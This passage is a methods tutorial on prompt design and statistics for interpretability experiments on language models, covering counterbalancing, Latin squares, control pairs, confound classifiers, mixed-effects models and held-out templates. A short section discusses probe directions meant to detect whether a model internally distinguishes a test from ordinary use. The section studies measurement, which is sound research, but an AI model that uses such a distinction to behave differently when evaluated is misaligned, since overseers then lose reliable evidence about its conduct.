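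2. List the nuisance factors. Write the two prompts one above the other and note every other difference in words, positions, token counts and token boundaries. Then note what all the planned prompts have in common, because those features limit the claim.
3. Decide how to treat each nuisance factor. Holding it constant means giving it one value in every prompt. Matching it means letting it vary between pairs but not within a pair. Crossing it means combining each of its values with each value of the target, equally often.
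4. Check token alignment in the finished prompts, using the tokenizer of the model under study. In Pythia's vocabulary, "uphold" is one token but "upholds" splits into "up" and "holds". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses only words whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens, which leaves 1,700 noun pairs and 367 verb pairs.
5. Test the set before running the experiment, with control pairs and a simple classifier.

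For the prompts "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", the decisions in step 3 could look like this:

| Nuisance factor | Treatment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence frame | Hold constant | The result applies only to this frame |
| Choice of subject noun | Match | Differences between nouns largely cancel within pairs |
| Token count | Match | Nouns whose plural takes an extra token drop out |
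| Number of the second noun | Cross | The set doubles in size |
| Frequency of the singular and plural forms | Measure and adjust | The result depends on a statistical model |

Crossing is the best way to control a factor that could plausibly produce the result by itself, but the number of versions grows quickly. Five nuisance factors with two values each give 32 versions of every pair.

Equal length matters even in experiments without patching. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) presents a method that subtracts the model's average internal values over many short texts from its values on one prompt. The texts are as long as the prompt, so whatever the model encodes about position cancels out. The paper still describes this average as a coarser control than a matched partner.

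The last row of the table covers factors that nobody can remove, such as a plural usually being rarer than its singular. *Persistent Priors* enters such factors into a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each while allowing for the others. A tenfold difference in word frequency was associated with 0.65 more interference from a word's familiar meaning, while token count had no clear effect. The adjustment works only if the regression describes the effect of frequency correctly. Matching does not depend on this, so it is preferable where suitable words exist.

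### The arithmetic of counterbalancing

Suppose an attention head favours the indirect object over the subject by an amount a, and also favours whichever person the prompt names first by an amount b. Its score is its contribution to the logit difference. In ABBA prompts the indirect object comes first, so the two preferences point the same way and the score is a + b. In BABA prompts they oppose each other and the score is a − b. Then

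- the mean of the two scores is ((a + b) + (a − b)) / 2 = a,
- half their difference is ((a + b) − (a − b)) / 2 = b.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the scores are 0.8 for ABBA and −0.4 for BABA. An experimenter who used only ABBA prompts would overstate the head's real preference for the indirect object by a factor of four, and one who used only BABA prompts would conclude that the head favors the wrong answer.

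A head may also prefer one of the names, perhaps because "Mary" is more common than "John" after "gave a drink to" in the training text. Call this preference c and let it be 0.3. One pair of names then needs four prompts:

| Prompt | Order | Answer | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | ABBA | Mary | a + b + c | 1.1 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | BABA | Mary | a − b + c | −0.1 |
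| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | ABBA | John | a + b − c | 0.5 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | BABA | John | a − b − c | −0.7 |

The mean of all four is 0.2, so a is 0.2. The ABBA prompts average 0.8 and the BABA prompts average −0.4, so b is half of 1.2, or 0.6. The prompts with the answer "Mary" average 0.5 and those with the answer "John" average −0.1, so c is half of 0.6, or 0.3.

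Using two of the four prompts removes only some of the bias. In a test on GPT-2 small, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) fills each IOI template twice, with the two names exchanged, to make 300 pairs of prompts. Exchanging the names throughout an ABBA prompt gives another ABBA prompt, so the pair's average, (1.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.8, is free of c but still includes b. To cancel b, the set also needs templates in both orders.

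A balanced set can become unbalanced when researchers discard prompts, such as those the model answers wrongly. If the mean effect is a + b on ABBA prompts and a − b on BABA prompts, and a share p of the remaining prompts is ABBA, the overall mean is a + (2p − 1)b. Suppose the set starts with 100 prompts in each order, with means of 0.8 for ABBA and −0.4 for BABA. Dropping 30 BABA prompts raises the overall mean from 0.2 to (100 × 0.8 − 70 × 0.4) / 170 = 0.31, an error of about 50%.

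Averaging within each condition and then across conditions gives each order equal weight again. Zhang and colleagues do this for agreement prompts that cross the number of the subject with the number of the second noun. They also report how many prompts survive in each combination, which is necessary because equal weighting does not correct for a change in the kind of prompt that survives. If the model fails mainly on BABA prompts with rare names, the names in the remaining BABA prompts are more common than those in the ABBA prompts. Discarding all four versions of a prompt whenever one fails avoids that problem but leaves fewer prompts.

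### Latin squares for larger sets

With 60 pairs of names, the four prompts above become 240. Running one prompt doesn't affect a language model's output on the next, so an experimenter can run them all. People remember what they have read, and will read a sentence differently if they have already seen it in another condition. Psychologists therefore often use a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol occurs once in every row and once in every column. Ronald Fisher popularized the design in the 1920s for agricultural trials, where it spread each treatment over the better and worse parts of a field.

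In a language experiment, the rows can be items and the columns lists. The numbers below stand for the four conditions, in the order of the table of prompts:

| Item | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Anna and Tom | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Kate and Paul | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Lisa and Mark | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each list contains every item once and every condition once, and each item appears in every condition across the four lists. With 60 items, the same rotation puts 15 items in each condition of each list. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), which compares people with reasoning models, divides 60 problems into four groups of 15 in this way, so that no participant sees the same problem in two tasks. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026), a collection of human reading times, rotates its sentences over six lists, each containing one sentence from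 each of 60 sets.

In experiments on models, a Latin square is mainly useful when there are too many combinations to run them all, as with the order of several options inside one prompt. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) presents ten approaches to therapy in each prompt, which can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The study uses ten of these orders, taken from a type of Latin square that E. J. Williams published in 1949. Across the ten orders, each option appears once in each position and once directly after each of the other options.

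In list 1 alone, condition 1 contains only Mary and John and condition 2 only Anna and Tom, so a difference between the conditions could come from the names. More items per list make this less likely, but only the full set of lists rules it out. Even then, the square assumes that each condition has about the same effect on every item.

### When the effects do not add up

We can calculate a and b for any head, whether or not they describe its behaviour. Suppose one head favours the indirect object by 0.4 when it comes first (ABBA) and by 0 when it comes second (BABA), giving a mean of 0.2. Another head favours the indirect object by 0.2 in both orders. Counterbalancing gives both heads the same mean, although 0.2 describes only the second head's behaviour. An experimenter should therefore report the score for each combination of conditions as well as the mean.

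Scores of 0.4 and 0 in these cells fit a head whose preference for the indirect object depends on the order of the names, but they also fit a head with two separate preferences of 0.2, one for the indirect object and one for the first name. A prompt in which no name occurs twice, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", would distinguish them. The head with two preferences should still favour Mary over John by 0.2, while the order-dependent head should favour neither.

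Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the four-prompt example, changing the order from BABA to ABBA raises the score by 1.2 whether the answer is Mary or John, so order and name do not interact. If the two increases differed, b would be their average.

The drug-name experiment has a built-in test for interaction. The part of the response that depends on having the real stem and the real affix together is

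p_RR − p_NR − p_RN + p_NN.

With the probabilities from the earlier example, the interaction is 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.15. A real stem raises the probability by 0.20 next to a real affix but by only 0.05 next to an invented one, so the average of 0.125 is wrong for both cases. The interaction is often the largest part of the effect. In the yes-or-no task of *What's in a Name?*, OLMo relied mainly on the whole name for 172 drugs and mainly on the affix for 80.

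An average can even hide a change of sign. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied a method for measuring whether a model internally distinguishes a test from ordinary use. The method averages the model's internal values separately over prompts that announce a test and prompts that do not, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction. It then scores that direction by how well it separates new prompts of the two kinds. Noël paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of presenting ordinary use, and used the same task text in all 36 combinations.

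With one announcement held fixed, changing the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. The correlations come from only four models, but each wording gave a similar trend on separate halves of the scoring items. Noël recommends reporting the score for every combination instead of a summary.

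### Control pairs that change only a nuisance factor

Counterbalancing controls only for the nuisance factors that the experimenter thought to include. Control pairs test how much a nuisance factor matters by changing it while keeping the target the same. If patching between the prompts in a control pair has as large an effect as patching between those in the main pairs, the experimenter cannot attribute the effect in the main pairs to the target.

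*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how much difference such a control can make. One attention head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed to carry the operation in prompts about adding and subtracting clock times. Disabling a group of five heads that included it damaged the answers, and a simple classifier could read task information from the group's output. When Quirke disabled the head and then restored its own values at the prompt's tokens, this repaired 82% of the damage.

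Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which multiplies the probability by about 3.4. A control source prompt that kept the computation and changed only the surface form raised the score by 1.338, so the head seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than the operation. Without this control, the first result would have looked like a transfer of "addition". Quirke gives no confidence intervals, so the difference between the two increases may be chance, but the addition patch clearly did not show the larger effect needed to claim that the head carries the operation.

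Quirke uses two other controls that would suit many patching experiments:

- A same-answer control keeps the answer and changes the computation. Adding two hours to 3:00 and subtracting two hours from 7:00 both give 5:00, for example. If patching between such prompts has a similar effect, the head may carry the answer instead of the operation.
- A same-prompt control patches a prompt with its own values. The result should be close to zero, and anything else points to an error in the procedure.

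*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) applies matching to prompts that teach a rule through examples. Its control source has the same rule and number of examples but uses different random tokens. Any effect that remains after this change can't depend on the particular tokens. As a second control, the study patches randomly chosen heads outside the circuit, and the main effect must exceed both controls.

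For IOI, a control pair for name order could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Kate gave a drink to" and the same prompt with "John and Mary". Neither name occurs twice, so only the order changes. If the head favours the first name by b, its preference for Mary over John should fall by 2b when John moves to the front. With b = 0.6, the drop would be 1.2, which is larger than the ABBA score of 0.8 and would be a reason not to use ABBA prompts alone.

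A small but nonzero control effect is harder to deal with, because subtracting it from the main effect is reasonable only if the two effects add. The experimenter should therefore report both effects and, if possible, cross the nuisance factor with the target.

### A classifier that sees only surface features

The other check, which requires no access to the model, is to train a simple classifier to predict each prompt's condition from nuisance features alone, such as token count, the position of a word or the identity of the filler words. If the classifier does better than chance on new prompts, at least one of those features varies with the condition.

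For IOI, the classifier could predict the answer using the first name in the prompt as its only feature. It is right every time on an ABBA-only set, where the first name is always the answer, but only half the time on a set with all four prompts for each pair of names.

The classifier's input features must exclude the target factor. In agreement prompts, the subject noun ("book" or "books") defines the condition and so always reveals it, which means the experimenter has to remove that noun from the features first.

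Noël checked a widely used set of 400 prompts, labelled as tests or ordinary use, and found that a classifier could separate the two kinds almost perfectly using only the words and phrases in each prompt. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, was 0.993, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" marked the tests, which were multiple-choice questions, and words such as "write" and "message" marked the real user requests. A direction that separates these prompts may therefore reflect their format. When Noël removed the meaning from a published direction by shuffling the labels used to derive it, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

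Some researchers now run this check on their own data. The dataset in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) has replies ranging from cold to warm. A classifier using seven surface features sorted them into three classes with 65.6% accuracy. Word count alone gave 48.3%, where guessing among equal classes would give 33%. The warmest reply was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of the sets. The study reports that length remains a shortcut, which is useful to anyone who reuses the data.

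Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, also repaired a dataset. They studied TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, which pairs a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions. Six features of the answers, which measure negation, hedging, length and word variety, separated true from false with an AUC of 0.715. The number of negations mattered most, since the right response to a misconception is often a denial. Their repair works as follows:

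1. Train the classifier and give each pair a score for how strongly its differences follow the overall pattern. A pair scores high if, for example, its true answer has many more negations than its false one.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score, retrain, and repeat until the AUC is no higher than 0.53.
3. Put back any removed pair that does not push the AUC above that limit.

Pruning left 476 pairs with an AUC of 0.528. It is convenient because it needs no new text, but it discarded 40% of the questions and tends to keep those where a denial is not the right answer. For prompts built from templates, it is better to find the confounding feature and rewrite the templates.

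Namjoo and colleagues keep both members of a pair on the same side of the train-test split. If one member is in the training data and its nearly identical partner is in the test data, the classifier tends to give the partner the same label, which is always wrong because paired prompts have opposite labels. The classifier can then score well below chance and hide a real confound. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure estimates chance performance for a particular prompt set. In Noël's data, this gave an average AUC of 0.515 with a standard deviation of 0.046.

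The choice of features matters as well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tries single words, pairs of adjacent words, short sequences of characters and character count, and uses the best of them as its baseline. These features could still miss a combination of distant words. In the four IOI prompts, neither the first name nor the name before "gave" reveals the order alone, but together they determine it. A small decision tree would find this because it can combine features. Chance performance on a small set is also weak evidence that the features don't predict the label. With 40 prompts, a classifier that guesses will often score between 35% and 65%.

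If the classifier succeeds and the data can't be changed, a study of what a model represents can still report how much accuracy the model's internal values add. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trains a probe on those values and subtracts the accuracy of the best baseline, which is either a classifier that sees only the question or one that always guesses the most common label. Patching experiments have no equivalent subtraction, so they need better prompts.

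### The objection that matched prompts are few and unnatural

Strict matching leaves few prompts, and they are often odd. The patching experiment in *Persistent Priors* had 32 suitable items for every model except one, which had 14. Quirke used 25 items for each type of task and a fixed set of templates. "The teachers the parent" is an unlikely start to a sentence, and dimiglimto is a made-up drug. Zhang and colleagues note that their hand-picked nouns are not a representative sample of English. A critic could say that such experiments only show how a model handles a few strange sentences.

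Adding more prompts reduces random error but not the error from a confound. In the example above, 100,000 ABBA prompts would still give an estimate of 0.8 for a true preference of 0.2. Matching also reduces random error, because whatever the two prompts share cancels in the difference between their scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, compared with 2 for unrelated prompts. Twenty-five matched pairs would then give the same precision as 250 unmatched pairs.

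Noël found that a single item gave almost the same direction as the full set, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, because the task text was identical across conditions. In another research group's dataset, where items varied in surface form, the corresponding figure was 0.14. But directions from different wordings of the announcement and the ordinary-use prompt had an average similarity of only 0.37. Tight matching therefore made a few items enough to find the direction for one wording, but it did not make the result generalize to other wordings.

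The complaint about unnatural prompts is more serious. An oddity that both prompts share does not bias the comparison, but the model may use a different mechanism on odd text, and matching would not reveal this. Once matched pairs have shown which explanation holds, researchers can test whether it also holds on ordinary text. Ordinary text has its own confounds, but they are unlikely to be the same ones, so agreement between the two kinds of evidence is more convincing than more evidence of either kind. Ordinary text can also suggest new pairs, as it did for Kissane and colleagues with the role of "and" in IOI.

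## Templates as a sample: how many, which, and with what error bars

Suppose an experimenter fills "When [A] and [B] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to" with 1,000 combinations of names, places and objects, balances the name order, and measures how much an intervention changes the logit difference. The average will be very precise for this template. But if the claim is about indirect object identification (IOI) in general, that precision is misleading, because the sample contains only one wording, and another could have given quite a different average.

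### Clark's argument

Psychologists who study language met this problem decades ago. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain it with a pet-food trial that uses seven cats, one for each day of the week. For 28 days, a researcher feeds that day's cat one recipe in the morning and another in the evening, and weighs what it eats. A simple test comparing the recipes across all 56 meals gives p = 0.09. But a cat that prefers one recipe will probably prefer it every week, so its eight meals are not eight independent pieces of evidence about cats in general.

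In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that experimenters, who already allowed for such habits in their human participants, should treat words and sentences the same way. Each word has peculiarities that affect every measurement made with it, so an effect that holds across participants may still hold only for the words on the list. Clark called ignoring this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The levels of a fixed effect, such as the two recipes, stay the same when someone repeats the experiment, while the levels of a random effect, such as the cats, are a sample, and a repetition would use different ones.

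Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) point out in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* that speakers can combine a finite stock of words without limit, so an experiment can test only a sample of sentences. The same is true of templates. An experiment on a language model usually has one participant, the model itself, so the results apply to that model, but the wordings and filler words used to test it are both samples.

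In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only between participants or only between items reported an effect at least ten times as often as they should have.

### The standard error of a mean over templates

The size of the problem follows from a short calculation. Write the effect on one prompt as

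effect = μ + u + e.

Here μ is the average effect over all wordings of the task, u is the amount by which this template's effect differs from μ, and e is the further difference due to the names and other fillers. The standard deviations of u and e are σ_T and σ_P.

1. Averaging n prompts from one template shrinks the variance of e to σ_P²/n. It does nothing to u, which is the same in all n prompts. The template's mean therefore has variance σ_T² + σ_P²/n.
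2. Averaging the means of T independently chosen templates divides that variance by T.
3. The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(σ_T²/T + σ_P²/(T·n)).

The table compares three ways of allocating about 1,000 prompts, using the illustrative values σ_T = 0.8 and σ_P = 1.0, in logits. The last column gives the share of experiments that would find a significant average effect at the 5% level if the true average effect were zero and the experimenter treated all prompts as independent.

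| Templates | Prompts per template | Correct standard error | Standard error if all prompts were independent | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 94% |
| 15 | 67 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 70% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 50% |

With a single template, the correct standard error is 25 times the apparent one. Researchers can't detect this from the data, because estimating σ_T requires at least two templates.

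Adding prompts to the same templates hardly helps. With 15 templates, going from 67 prompts each to 670 lowers the standard error only from 0.209 to 0.207, and cutting to 10 each raises it only to 0.22. If writing and checking a template takes as much effort as running 100 prompts, the most efficient number of prompts per template is √100 × σ_P/σ_T, or about 12. When σ_T is much smaller than σ_P, more prompts per template are worthwhile.

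### Random intercepts and random slopes

A mixed-effects model estimates fixed and random effects together. For an experiment with a control condition (X = 0) and a test condition (X = 1), it could be

logit difference = β₀ + T₀ + N₀ + (β₁ + T₁ + N₁)·X + e.

The fixed effect β₁ is the average difference between the conditions. T₀ is the template's random intercept, which raises or lowers the logit difference by the same amount in both conditions. T₁ is its random slope, the amount by which the difference between conditions for that template deviates from β₁. N₀ and N₁ are the random intercept and slope for each set of names. Templates and names are crossed when every set of names appears in every template.

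Subtracting the control score from the test score in a matched pair removes T₀ and N₀ but leaves T₁ and N₁, so matching does not solve the problem of generalizing to new wordings. A mixed-effects model with only random intercepts also fails to account for T₁ and N₁. In simulations by Barr and colleagues, such models could have "catastrophically high" false positive rates when the manipulation's effect varied across participants or items.

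In the R software that Bates helped to write, the full model takes one line:

`logit_diff ~ condition + (1 + condition | template) + (1 + condition | names)`

Researchers disagree about which random effects to keep. Baayen and colleagues use the data to decide whether each one is needed. In their example, a small invented data set (three participants, three words, 18 reaction times) can't support all the parameters in the full model, so they simplify it until only random intercepts remain, with no significant loss of fit (p = 0.23). Barr and colleagues reply that someone testing a hypothesis fixed in advance should include every random slope that the design allows. They found that using the data to choose the slopes gave little or no extra power.

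The second position seems better for templates. Three templates, like three participants, are too few for a test to detect differences in their slopes, so a nonsignificant result is no reason to assume that the slopes are equal. There is also good evidence that models process different templates differently.

Random slopes need several prompts per template in each condition, because with only one, we can't tell variation in the slope from random error (Barr, 2013, *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*). Barr also covers experiments on interactions, such as whether a repeated name matters more in ABBA than in BABA order. The model needs a template slope for the interaction itself if every template occurs in both orders and both conditions, but only for the condition if each template has just one order.

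### The "Mary Park" test by template

The t statistic for the "Mary Park" test, 3.09, is the mean drop of 0.23 in the logit difference divided by 0.84/√128 = 0.074, which treats the 128 pairs as independent. They come from 8 templates crossed with 16 pairs of names, so the variance of the mean is

σ_T²/8 + σ_N²/16 + σ_e²/128,

where σ_T and σ_N are the standard deviations of the drop between templates and between name pairs, and σ_e covers the rest.

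The published figures do not include σ_T, but a modest value would change the conclusion. Suppose the name pairs do not differ and σ_T is 0.3, which would account for 13% of the total variance. The standard error is then 0.13 instead of 0.074, and t falls to 1.8. With eight templates, t has to exceed 2.36 to be significant at the 5% level. A σ_T of 0.18, accounting for about 5% of the variance, would be enough to lower t to that threshold.

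The original analysis also reported p ≈ 0.002 from a test that randomly flips the signs of the drops. That test cannot have flipped whole templates together, because eight templates allow only 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p is 2/256, or about 0.008.

A template-level analysis needs only the existing data:

1. Average the 16 drops within each template. This gives eight numbers, which should be published.
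2. Divide the mean of the eight by their standard deviation over √8. The result is a t with 7 degrees of freedom.
3. Do the same with the 16 name pairs, averaging over templates, to get a t with 15 degrees of freedom.
4. Combine the two tests, or fit the mixed-effects model to all 128 pairs.

Step 4 is necessary because each of the two tests allows for only one source of variation. Clark's solution was a statistic called min F′, which equals F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are the squares of the two t values. If the t for templates were 2.5 and the t for names 2.9, both would be significant. But F₁ would be 6.25 and F₂ would be 8.41, so min F′ would be 3.6, below the significance threshold of about 4.5 for this design. Barr and colleagues found that min F′ can be too cautious, especially when the effect varies little between units, and that full mixed-effects models do not have this problem.

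If the analysis were inconclusive, the remedy would be more templates rather than more names. With σ_T = 0.3 and the same 16 name pairs, an experimenter would need roughly 20 templates for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.23.

### Choosing templates that differ

The formula assumes the templates are independent draws, and near-copies are not. If the effects of any two templates have correlation r, the first term under the square root becomes σ_T²(1 + (T − 1)r)/T. With 15 templates and r = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.58 instead of 0.21. These 15 templates contain about as much information on wording as two independent ones.

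Changing "When" to "After" at the start of a sentence produces a near-copy, and so do some of the changes in published prompt sets. For arithmetic, Mueller and colleagues use six templates per operation to ensure they isolate robust behaviour. Three of the six for addition are questions beginning "How much is", "What is" and "What is the result of". One is a statement ("The sum of 27 and 64 is:"), and the other two are the formula with and without spaces. An experimenter might reasonably count these as three kinds of wording rather than six.

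Better templates differ in features that could plausibly change the mechanism. For IOI, these include the grammar that links the two names, the distance between them, the order in which they appear, and the grammatical role of the repeated name. For example:

- "When [A] and [B] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to" is the familiar frame.
- "[B] took a [OBJECT] to the [PLACE] because [A] needed one. [B] lent it to" has no "and" and puts the names in separate clauses.
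- "The [OBJECT] at the [PLACE] was for [A]. It was a present from [B], and before leaving, [B] handed it to" is longer and introduces the recipient first.
- "[A] thanked [B] at the [PLACE], because the [OBJECT] had been a gift from [B] to" repeats a name that is not the subject of the last clause.

All four frames end in "to", so results from them would still not cover prompts that end in another word. The experimenter should also check that the model can do the task on each frame, and report the frames on which it fails.

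Template features such as length and name order can be confounded with each other. If all the long templates name the recipient first, a difference in results between long and short templates could come from length or name order. Writing each frame in both name orders, with counterbalanced names, avoids this. Otherwise, the experimenter can list the features in a table and choose templates so that each combination occurs at least twice. Three features with two values each would need at least 16 templates.

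Any set of templates is a convenience sample, because there is no list of all possible wordings to draw from at random. The error bars therefore apply only to the kinds of wording the writer was likely to think of. Asking several people to write templates without seeing the existing ones, or adapting sentences from ordinary text, would broaden that range.

### Testing on held-out templates

A held-out test checks whether a mechanism found on some templates also accounts for the model's behaviour on others. The experimenter has to split the data by template, because a random split of prompts puts every wording in both halves and the test then covers only new combinations of fillers.

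Mueller and colleagues divided the 43 IOI templates in their benchmark into four groups with no overlap, did the same with the names, objects and places, and generated 10,000 prompts from each group. Researchers find circuits on the training prompts, tune their methods on the validation prompts, and can check results on a public test set as often as they like. They upload their circuits to be scored on a private test set, which stays hidden, so nobody can adjust a method to its wordings.

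For each search method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges and plot faithfulness, or how closely the circuit matches the model, against circuit size. The score is the area between that curve and the ideal value of 1, so 0 is best. Each cell gives the public score followed by the private one.

| Search method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
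|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, the standard method | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28, 0.30 | 0.62, 0.24 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.84, 0.82 |
| Randomly chosen edges | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.74, 0.75 |

The scores barely change, with one exception that looks like a misprint. Information flow routes, a method that selects edges by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, seems to improve from 0.62 to 0.24 on Qwen. But the benchmark also reports the area under the same curve, which is 0.36 on the private set. The score is the curve's average distance from 1, so it must be at least 0.64. The score and the area add up to 1.00 for this method in all the other IOI results, so the private score is probably 0.64.

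Neither the public nor the private test templates occur in the training set, so comparing their scores does not compare familiar wordings with new ones. EAP-IG's scores, which are close to 0 on both sets, are better evidence for generalization. In four models, circuits found on one group of templates carried over to two other groups.

This evidence is weaker for small circuits. The score weights circuits by the range of sizes they cover, so circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges count for half of it, while those with less than 10%, the kind researchers hope to explain, count for only about a tenth. A large circuit can also pass by including the edges needed for each kind of wording, even if no single prompt uses them all. Each score is also an average over a whole test set, so a failure on one template could go unnoticed.

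Reporting the result for each held-out template would fix the last problem and show how little a few successes prove. If a circuit works on all ten held-out templates, its failure rate on similar templates could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If it works on 43 out of 43, that limit falls to about 7%.

A stricter test holds out a whole kind of wording. One could search for the circuit on templates that join the names with "and", then test it on templates that do not. In GPT-2 small, we have a specific reason to expect the circuit to do worse on the second set, because the model's position signal depends partly on the word "and".

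### Pooling templates that use different mechanisms

The comparisons of name order and wording suggest that different templates engage different circuits. If so, an average over templates may describe a mechanism that the model never uses. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether claims about a task's circuit hold when the template changes, but this is not yet standard practice.

An experimenter should not pool prompts from different templates before the analysis, but can average the results afterwards. This means estimating the effect in each template, publishing all the estimates, and then reporting their mean and spread. If the estimates fall into two groups, the experimenter should look for the feature that separates them and report the groups separately.

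Suppose the 15 templates in the illustrative table have a mean effect of 1.0. The 95% interval for the average effect over all wordings is about 1.0 ± 0.45, which excludes zero, but the interval for the effect in one new template is about 1.0 ± 1.8, or −0.8 to 2.8. The intervention works on average, but on a new wording it could have no effect or the opposite effect. Adding templates narrows the first interval towards zero width, while the second cannot become much narrower than ±1.6, because the effect really does vary between wordings. The second interval matters more for anyone who wants to control a model's behaviour on untested prompts. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest using the overlap between the circuits of different templates as a guide to how far to trust an intervention.

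(The spread of the observed template means slightly overstates σ_T, because each mean has its own sampling error. Subtracting σ_P²/n from their variance corrects for this. With 67 prompts per template the correction is negligible, but with five it is not.)

Circuits need error bars too, but Méloux and colleagues note that researchers seldom report any. They recommend repeating the whole search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and reporting the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. In their experiments, the index averaged over models and tasks was 0.56 for bootstrap samples and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

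These figures are not enough to conclude that wording matters less than the choice of prompts, because the paraphrase figure leaves out the agreement task, where Wu and colleagues found an almost complete split between groups of templates. Paraphrases of a whole prompt set may also stay closer to the original than separately written templates would.

Their bootstrap resamples individual prompts, so it does not measure uncertainty about wording. A circuit found on a single template could easily pass the 0.8 threshold and still fail on every other template. To measure that uncertainty, the experimenter can draw whole templates with replacement and keep all of each one's prompts. With 15 templates, 15 draws include about ten different ones on average, so each repetition of the search leaves out about five wordings. An edge that appears in nearly all of the resulting circuits probably does not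 depend on any particular template, while one that appears only when certain templates are in the sample is probably specific to them. A separate search on those templates would confirm this.
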